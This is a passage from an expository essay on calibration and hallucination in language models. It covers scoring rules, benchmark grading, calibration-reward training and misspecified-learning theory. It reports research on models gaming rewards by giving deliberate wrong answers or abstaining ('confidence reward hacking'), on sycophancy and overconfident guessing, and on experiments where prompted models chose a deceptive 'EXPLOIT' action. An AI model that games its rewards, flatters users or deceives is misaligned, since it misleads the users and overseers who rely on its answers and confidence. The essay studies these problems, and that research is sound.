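Forecasters with very different evidence can also have identical records. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes two people who each see one of two fair coin tosses and predict whether the results differ. Each should say 50%, although they would know the answer if they shared what they had seen. Someone who had seen neither coin would also say 50%, and all three would be perfectly calibrated.

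Calibration doesn't require knowledge of the events. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses each outcome to make her fail. She has to pick her forecasts partly at random. If she were forecasting rain and the adversary could predict her forecasts, he would make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Over the years, rain will follow about 70% of her 70% forecasts, but she may have no reason to expect it on any particular day she makes one.

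## How training rewards shape stated confidence

Developers first train a language model with a proper scoring rule, then switch to rewards that mostly ignore the model's stated confidence. In pretraining, the loss for each word of the text is the logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Later stages reward whole answers for being correct or for pleasing a rater.

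### What next-word prediction does to calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument that pretraining should leave a model calibrated. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose these texts make up 60% of real text, but the model gives them 70% of its probability. A developer could multiply the probability of everything in A by a factor s and then rescale so that the total is still 100%. The average loss would change by

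−p(A) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s p̂(A)),

where p(A) is the true share, 0.6, and p̂(A) is the model's, 0.7. At s = 1, the derivative is p̂(A) − p(A), or 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. Training searches for adjustments that lower the loss, so it should find this one if the model is flexible enough to make it. The argument covers only a single threshold, which makes it weaker than a guarantee of low expected calibration error (ECE).

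The probability of a text also differs from the probability of an answer, because a model can give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to meanings. They sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model's most common answers have 70% confidence but are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making every wording of those answers a little less likely. To do that, it needs some estimate of what it will answer before it writes the first word.

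Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models, which have had only pretraining, to be calibrated when they answer directly. They did not expect calibration when a model reasons at length first, because its answer then depends on reasoning it has not yet written. They tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any answer style. The theory behind the prediction is only partly proved, and much of the support comes from these experiments.

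### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Suppose a base model assigns a 20% probability to 1974 as the year an obscure novel was published and spreads the rest over other years. It will state "1974" as fact one time in five and state another year as fact the rest of the time. Those frequencies may be perfectly calibrated, but most of the answers are false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that some result from fitting text well, even if the training text contains no errors.

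Their argument compares writing valid text with recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and the other half are errors, picked at random from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if an examiner counts a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

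err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is how often the model writes an error, err_iiv is how often it fails the "is it valid?" test, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the gap between p̂(A) and p(A) for the accepted texts. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it writes. If it rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of real text, then, apart from the gap δ, it must give a tenth of its probability to rejected texts. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. The factor of two arises because each kind of failure concerns only half the test.

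The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as a birthday example shows. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It gets half the test wrong, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. By the bound, its error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

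Alan Turing estimated how much of a distribution a sample has missed by counting the share of its examples that appear exactly once. This works because an example removed at random would be missing from the rest only if it had appeared once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They prove this for facts that a model can't infer from a pattern, and they show that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to this minimum. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training data repeat them many times.

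A developer can avoid such errors by giving up calibration in this sense. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be terrible at predicting text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that models trained to be helpful and honest should be poorly calibrated as predictors of text. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. A model that says "I don't know" where an obituary would give a date predicts obituaries badly, but it can still be honest about its confidence.

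### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit when it does not know, but most tests discourage this. When a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being correct earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained fabrications.

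Grading on accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Methods that reduce hallucination can look like failures when they are judged by accuracy. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers because some of the withheld answers were right, so a developer who chose between methods by accuracy would reject this one.

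Newer models can also be highly accurate and still guess often. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 scored 57% on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience when OpenAI released it in April 2026, the highest accuracy on that test up to then. It also reports that the model gave a confident wrong answer nearly nine times in ten when a question went beyond what it knew.

Leaderboards affect models only indirectly, through developers' choices of data and methods. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models that reason before answering, affects them directly. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and awards one point if they match and none otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several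 paragraphs, and then asked it how confident it was. It was right 63.0% of the time, its ECE and average Brier penalty were both 0.37, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that claimed to be 100% certain of every answer would get the same figures.

The base model was already badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53 and an accuracy of 39.7%, so the reward does not explain all of this overconfidence. Training reduced the ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the confidence the model was already stating. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Rewards based only on whether an answer is right neither encourage nor discourage overstated confidence.

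The base model's overconfidence need not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model gave each answer, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to reason and then write down a number. Because that number is also text, pretraining rewards a model for writing the number a person would probably have written at that point, which may have little to do with how often the model is right.

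### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the grading so that admitting ignorance is sometimes the best response. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" earns zero, an answer with probability p of being correct is worth p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p exceeds L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t can set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for the penalty, which gives

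L = t/(1 − t).

The table applies this to a guess with a 20% chance of being correct and a fairly confident answer with an 80% chance. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

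The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. An examiner could get the same result by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. At a threshold of 0.75, a model would get 0.75 points for abstaining and one point for a correct answer, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, and several national exams still do. Kalai and colleagues add that developers should state the penalty in the question, and should build such penalties into the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do better under some grading schemes and a model that usually guesses will do better under others, and people will disagree about which scheme is fair. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best under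 all of them by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini, which scored lower than o4-mini under the usual grading, became the more accurate of the two when the prompts included the scoring rules.

Grading can make abstaining worthwhile, but a model may still have to learn when to abstain. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* mostly abstained at the wrong times, even when the prompt stated the penalty.

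### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues built a reward that depends on what the model says about its confidence. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), a model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q. It earns one point if the answer is correct and then pays the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

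p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The Brier score is proper, so the model does best by stating q = p. The term in brackets is then p(1 − p), and the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. For example, a model with 20% credence in 1974 and 15% in 1973 that reports its confidence honestly earns 0.04 on average for saying 1974 and 0.0225 for saying 1973. If it says 1974 and claims to be certain, it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Guessing still earns more than silence under RLCR, since 0.04 is more than the zero the model would earn for an answer that is certain to be wrong. But the user now learns that the guess is only 20% likely to be right.

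The obvious alternative is the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes without limit. With one point for a correct answer, the average reward for an honest report becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, right or wrong. If it has an even chance of being right and says so, its expected reward is 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence, its reward is 0, because ln(1 − 0) = 0. A reward meant to make the model honest would therefore teach it to give wrong answers on purpose when it was unsure.

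Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the rewards are proper, the average reward for honestly reporting p, the probability of being right, changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). A higher chance of being right therefore increases the average reward as long as f(c) is at least as large as g(c) at every confidence. The difference f(c) − g(c) grows with confidence, so a developer has to check only the lowest confidence. RLCR passes because, near zero confidence, it gives zero for both right and wrong answers. The logarithmic score fails because, as confidence approaches zero, the reward for a correct answer falls without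 limit while the reward for a wrong answer approaches zero.

A bounded penalty can also fail if it is large compared with the point given for a correct answer. Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR makes the average reward p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative below p = 0.5. With the logarithmic score, the average reward is zero at about p = 0.648 and negative below it.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they randomly removed some source paragraphs, and on the easiest of three groups of problems from DeepMath, a collection of math questions.

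| Reward | Average reward for an honest report | A deliberate error pays when p is below | HotpotQA, modified: easy / medium / hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | never | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | p² | never | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 2p² − p | 0.5 | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.648 | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% | 0.0% |
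| Brier penalty alone | −p(1 − p) | 1 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty or adding the logarithmic score caused the largest proportional drop in accuracy on the hard questions, which is consistent with a model that stops attempting questions it predicts it will get wrong. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On the original HotpotQA, these two rewards barely affected accuracy, but the Brier penalty alone again reduced it to zero. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the problem appears. A reward can also pass their test and still produce poor results. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores passes, but it cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

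A developer who prefers the logarithmic score can use it safely by giving it less weight and limiting how close stated confidence can get to 0% or 100%. Tan and colleagues divided the score by ln 202, or about 5.3, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained for correctness alone. They also designed some rewards that penalize overconfidence slightly less than underconfidence, and others that penalize it slightly more. Models trained with the first kind generally ended up more overconfident than models trained with the second, so a developer can choose the direction in which a model is likely to err.

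Tan and colleagues also show how these rewards relate to the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose. An exam could repeat the same question at every threshold t between 0 and 1, each time with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Stating a confidence of c would count as answering every version with a threshold below c and leaving the others blank. If each version has a weight of 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 2c − c² in total and a wrong one loses c², the same rewards as in RLCR.

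### Results of training on confidence

A simpler way to prevent deliberate errors is to reward only the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer each question and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treated the answer as fixed and used the logarithmic score to train only the confidence. The model could not improve its reward by changing the answer, and its accuracy on the trivia questions used in training stayed at 63.1%.

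The table compares the ECE of models trained on confidence with that of similar models. RLCR is compared with a model trained for correctness alone, and Rewarding Doubt with the original model.

| Method | Questions | ECE of comparison model | ECE after training on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA, modified (used in training) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| RLCR | Mathematics (used in training) | 0.26 | 0.10 |
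| RLCR, trained on HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Trivia (used in training) | 0.346 | 0.023 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Medical exams | 0.448 | 0.115 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Common-sense questions | 0.282 | 0.293 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA. The model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the model trained for correctness alone. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt both worked much better on the kind of question used in training. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and Rewarding Doubt did not reduce calibration error at all on common-sense questions, although the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experiments used small models, so they do not establish how well the methods work at the scale of leading systems.

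Before training, the Llama model usually rated its confidence in its trivia answers at 8 out of 10 or higher. Yet a probe trained on the model's activations could estimate the chance that its answers were right with an ECE of only 0.019. This suggests that the original fault lay in how the model expressed its confidence, since it already contained good information about its own reliability. In the obscure novel example, the equivalent would be a model that has a reasonable 20% credence but expresses it misleadingly. However, a probe can also find information that a model never uses.

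### What human raters reward

Developers also train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters who cannot check when a novel came out can judge only how the answer reads. Suppose they approve a flat "1974" 70% of the time and "perhaps 1974, but I doubt it" 50% of the time. If the reward equals the approval rate, dropping the doubt raises it by 0.2, whether the model's credence in 1974 is 20% or 90%.

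Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues report. According to a review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found that five deployed assistants tended to agree with their users, and that people preferred answers that agreed with them. A model trained on such preferences may become more confident when the user agrees and less confident when the user objects, even if neither reaction gives it new evidence about the facts.

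A model's confidence can also depend on who gave the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer from a user. Attributing the answer to a different speaker should make no difference to whether it is right, so at least one of the two levels of confidence must be unwarranted.

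Leng and colleagues tried to correct the bias by retraining reward models to favour high confidence only when the answer was right. This had little effect in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison. On the trivia questions, the two versions of the method produced ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, compared with 0.346 for the original Llama model and 0.023 for the model trained with the logarithmic score. Correcting what a reward model has learned from people may be harder than using a scoring rule, but a scoring rule needs known answers, and many questions that people put to chatbots have none.

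The most widely cited evidence that training after pretraining damages calibration comes from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the letters A to D matched how often those letters were correct. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less well. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two Llama 2 models and found that the base version was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

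These comparisons do not show that the models' beliefs got worse. Suppose a model has 60% credence in B, 20% in C and 10% in each of the other two letters. A text predictor should give the letters those probabilities. If the model chose letters at random in those proportions, it would be right 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42% of the time. If it always chose B, it would be right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability the model gives B towards 100%, while its credence in B may remain at 60%. After such training, a letter's probability indicates what the model will choose and no longer indicates how likely it considers that answer.

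Preference training also corrects some false beliefs, or at least stops models from repeating them. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters are more likely to recognise a well-known myth than a wrong date in an obscure biography, so the same round of training could remove the myth and make the model state the wrong date more confidently.

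### Rival explanations of hallucination

Some researchers regard hallucination as a consequence of the limits of computation. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list every model in some computable class (h₀, h₁, h₂, …) and every possible question (s₀, s₁, s₂, …). They define the true answer to each question sᵢ to differ from model hᵢ's answer, so every model gets at least one question wrong, however long its developers train it. They also use the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for every case. If a model were wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would solve the problem, so any model that always answers must be wrong infinitely often.

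These proofs are about correct answers and have little bearing on confidence. The first defines the correct answers to make the models fail, so it does not show that they will fail on any question people actually ask. The second applies only to a model that must answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues say that a model that refuses to answer reveals its incompleteness, but an incomplete model can still be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' program with a list of answers and a calculator cannot answer most questions, but it never states a falsehood.

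Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model of limited size cannot store unlimited facts. This argument is more relevant to birthdays, but again it explains why a model doesn't know a date, not why it gives one anyway.

Another explanation is that models learn from bad data. If every catalogue misdates a novel, a model will repeat the mistake with high confidence, and changing the reward for guessing won't help unless the grader has better information than the catalogues. But bad data cannot explain every error. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. Assuming both had similar training data, V3 probably failed because it was poor at this kind of task, not because of a lack of facts or the limits of computation.

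RLCR offers the clearest test of whether rewards explain overconfidence. Damani and colleagues trained two models from the same base model on the same questions, changing only the reward and the accompanying request for a confidence estimate. Accuracy stayed about the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA differed by a factor of twelve. The models had the same data and computational limits, and neither had preference training, so none of these can explain the difference. Preference training may still add to overconfidence in chatbots. To measure how much, a developer could ask the same questions after every stage of training and compare the results of training with raters who check facts and with raters who don't.

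A larger experiment could separate the explanations by training base models on biographies of invented people, controlling how many birthdays appear only once and how many are wrong. If Kalai and colleagues are right about pretraining, a base model should make more errors as the share of birthdays that appear once rises, even if every date is correct. False dates that appear many times should instead produce confident, consistent errors. The developer could then train copies of each model with different rewards. Penalizing wrong answers should make a model say "I don't know" instead of guessing rare birthdays, without teaching it any new dates. Rewarding approval from raters who can't check the dates should make its guesses sound more certain. Computability theory can't be used to predict any of these results, because a simple table of names and dates could answer every question.

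## False beliefs that an agent's own objective does not correct

A reward that ignores stated confidence does not penalise a model for overstating it. False beliefs can persist even in an agent that learns from experience and pursues its goal competently, although acting on them can reduce its reward. An error may have no effect on the reward, the agent's own choices may hide the evidence against it, or a forecast may change the event it is about. An agent's objective is hard to infer from its behaviour, so the clearest examples come from settings where researchers specify the objective.

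### Errors that cost nothing

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong such a model can be without affecting the agent's plans. Many agents estimate the value v(s) of each situation s by repeating the update

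v(s) ← average of [r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. The average covers the actions the agent might take and the results its world model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

For example, a warehouse robot takes a lift that stops at the first floor half the time and the second floor half the time. The robot can recharge on either floor, so arriving at either is worth 10 points. A model in which the lift always stops at the first floor gives the ride a value of 10, and so does the true model, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If the robot later has to deliver a parcel to the second floor, and only arriving there earns the 10 points, the ride is worth 5, but the false model gives it a value of 0. Grimm and colleagues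 prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of models that give the same values as the true one, until only the true one is left.

They also prove that the model that best predicts the next situation may not be value equivalent to the truth, even if the agent could have learned a model that was. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that a small network that learns to predict images, for example, may reproduce the background well and neglect a small moving object that matters for the task, because the background accounts for more of the prediction error.

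Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train the world model for accuracy but want it to produce reward. In one experiment, a controller using a world model to balance a pole on a moving cart earned 176 points. The researchers then adjusted the model's last layer to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of predictive accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score slightly improved. This was a deliberate attack, but they also compared 1,000 ordinarily trained models. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from an expert's runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the full range of situations.

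Later researchers have tried to combine the two objectives. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the world model and the policy on a single objective, so that improving either raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Their policy also learns to avoid situations where the model's predictions are unrealistic, which limits the harm from those errors without necessarily correcting them. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed many such remedies and still considered it an open question how best to learn a world model. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

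The robot's belief about the lift is false. If its sensors have recorded arrivals at the second floor, the belief is also unwarranted. If they record only the battery level, the robot has no evidence against the belief, but its certainty is still unjustified. Judged by the robot's own objective, the belief is not a fault until the parcels arrive.

Exploration doesn't correct this kind of error. If training measures only mistakes about value, a thousand more rides will leave the belief unchanged, because it causes no such mistakes. To correct it, the robot would have to practise other tasks or learn to predict which floor it reaches. With a small network, this extra training could make things worse, because a model with good overall accuracy may not be accurate enough where the task requires it, as Lambert and colleagues point out.

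### Errors that the agent's choices hide

An agent chooses between two options in every round. It knows that option A gives 0.5 points. It believes that option B gives 0.3, but B really gives 0.8. The agent therefore always chooses A and receives 0.5, as it expected. All its data fit its beliefs, yet it gets 0.3 points less per round than it would by choosing B.

The agent's belief about B is false, but it is consistent with everything the agent has observed. It is warranted if the figure of 0.3 came from a reliable report that has since gone out of date, but not if it was an arbitrary starting value. The belief makes the agent do worse by its own objective, but the agent never observes anything that shows this.

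Exploration can work here. If B always yields the same number of points, one try reveals it. But the agent has a reason to try B only if it is unsure. Suppose its estimate of 0.3 averages an 80% chance that B yields 0.175 and a 20% chance that it yields 0.8. Trying B gives up an expected 0.2 points, but has a 20% chance of revealing an option that yields 0.3 points more in every later round, an average gain of 0.06 per round. Trying B is therefore worthwhile if at least four more rounds will follow. An agent that is certain B yields 0.3, or that considers only the current round, will never try it. If B might also destroy the agent's equipment, even a patient and uncertain agent could reasonably avoid it.

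### Wrong models that survive experiments

Experiments may also fail if the agent can't represent the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that learn sensibly but consider only a limited set of possibilities, none of which may be right. For a single agent, they measure how badly a candidate belief θ fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × E[ln (Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))].

Here σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of consequence y, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability according to θ. The expectation E is over the true consequences, and the sum is over all actions. A strategy σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

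1. The strategy is optimal given what the agent believes.
2. The agent gives credence only to the candidates θ that have the lowest K, given that strategy.

An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so beliefs about it don't affect the fit. The agent that always takes option A is therefore in equilibrium as long as it believes B yields less. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' theorem converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

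In one example, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. She sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so her average revenue is 68 or 20, respectively, and she should always charge 2. She assumes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line is 42 − 4 × price, so both true values fall outside her ranges. If she always charged 2, her best-fitting line would be 40 − 3 × price. This line predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so she would try that price. The poor sales would then change her estimate and lead her back to the low price.

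In equilibrium, she charges 10 in one period out of 36 on average and believes that b is 10/3. Both prices then appear to bring in about 66.7, so she sees no reason to change. She loses an average of 1.33 per period even though she keeps testing both prices forever. More testing can't reduce this loss, because if she charged 10 less often, her best-fitting line would again favour that price.

The seller's belief is false and makes her do worse by her own objective. It also conflicts with her records, since she expects 6.7 sales at the high price and gets 2. Her belief is the best of those she considers, but someone with the same records who considered more possibilities would reject it. She would learn more from checking whether her best line fits the data than from collecting more data.

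An agent with a wrong model can sometimes still reach correct beliefs by running the right kind of experiment. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who tends to criticise bad performances and praise good ones. If performance varies by chance, students usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, whatever she says. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. If she instead chose between praise and criticism by tossing a coin, she would correctly estimate that neither has any effect.

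Most of this research takes the agent's wrong model as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when such agents could survive competition with others, judging them by their actual payoffs.

### Applying the theory to language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception in language models. It argues that these behaviours can be rational for a system with a wrong model of the world.

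In their account of sycophancy, an assistant either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects her, and earns a point if she approves. She approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The assistant assumes that these probabilities add up to 1, so it can't represent a user who usually approves of both. If it agrees in a share π of cases, its best-fitting estimate of p_S is

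θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 90% of the time. An assistant that always agrees has a θ* of 0.6, so it expects corrections to succeed only 40% of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing, and its approval rate stays 30 percentage points lower than it could be. Exploring by correcting users in 10% of cases doesn't change its preference, because θ* is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. Its preference changes only when it corrects users more than 20% of the time. An assistant that estimated the two probabilities separately could discover its mistake from far fewer corrections.

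Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist in this model if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. For an assistant with a correct model, p_H would only need to be greater than p_S. If both are below 0.5, whatever the assistant does most often soon looks like the worse choice, so it alternates forever. They use the same equations for hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a less fluent truth in place of correction.

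In one model of deception, an agent earns 10 points for honesty and 100 for successful deception, and loses 100 if it gets caught. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%, because at 45% its expected payoff equals that of honesty (100 × 0.55 − 100 × 0.45 = 10). An agent that can't believe the risk is above 10% will therefore keep deceiving however often it gets caught, while one that can't believe the risk is below 90% will never deceive. If an agent can believe values on both sides of 45% and the real risk is higher than that, trying deception will teach it to be honest. But if it never tries, it may be honest only because it happens to hold an untested, pessimistic belief about the risk.

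Xu and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano, without retraining them. In the first experiment, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose "AGREE" or "CORRECT". The researchers prompted it to maximise a satisfaction score, which depended on p_S and p_H. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see the previous ten. As predicted, models nearly always corrected the user when only correction usually succeeded, and mostly agreed when only agreement did. Their choices varied widely when both usually succeeded, and they switched most often when both usually failed.

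Much simpler learners would behave similarly. A learner that repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure will switch 80% of the time if both actions succeed 20% of the time, and 20% of the time if both succeed 80% of the time. A learner that sticks with whatever has worked could settle on either action when both usually succeed, as the agent that never tries option B does. Neither learner requires the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. Xu and colleagues compare the models with an agent that knows the true probabilities, but they don't measure the models' estimates of how likely each action is to succeed. A more direct test would be to show a model a record in which both actions usually succeeded and ask it to estimate the two probabilities.

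The experiment also provides no separate evidence about hallucination, because no model had to invent a fact. It does not show that sycophancy arises this way during training either. Even if the theory is right, the false belief behind sycophancy is about what users reward, so a model can agree that the earth is flat while believing that it is round. Its belief about users would be false and would make it do worse by its own objective, and any record of users welcoming corrections would be evidence against that belief.

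The second experiment used the payoffs from the deception model, with "EXPLOIT" as the deceptive action and "REPORT" as the honest one. One prompt told the model that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this estimate, even after failures. Another told it that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority. With the first prompt, the model chose "EXPLOIT" almost every time, even when it always got caught. With the second, it almost never chose "EXPLOIT", even when there was no risk. A third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%, and it then chose "EXPLOIT" at rates between those two extremes.

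This is weak evidence that beliefs cause deception, because the first two prompts dictated the beliefs and one of them also changed the model's priorities. The results mainly show that the models followed instructions. Xu and colleagues still recommend building systems that can't believe deception is safe enough to be worthwhile. Such a system would have a false belief by design wherever the risk of deceiving was actually low.

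### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, holding a belief has not made it true. But a public forecast can influence the event it describes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system publishes a probability of p, the real probability becomes

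f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is a fixed point if it is accurate once published, so that f(p) = p. In this example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%.

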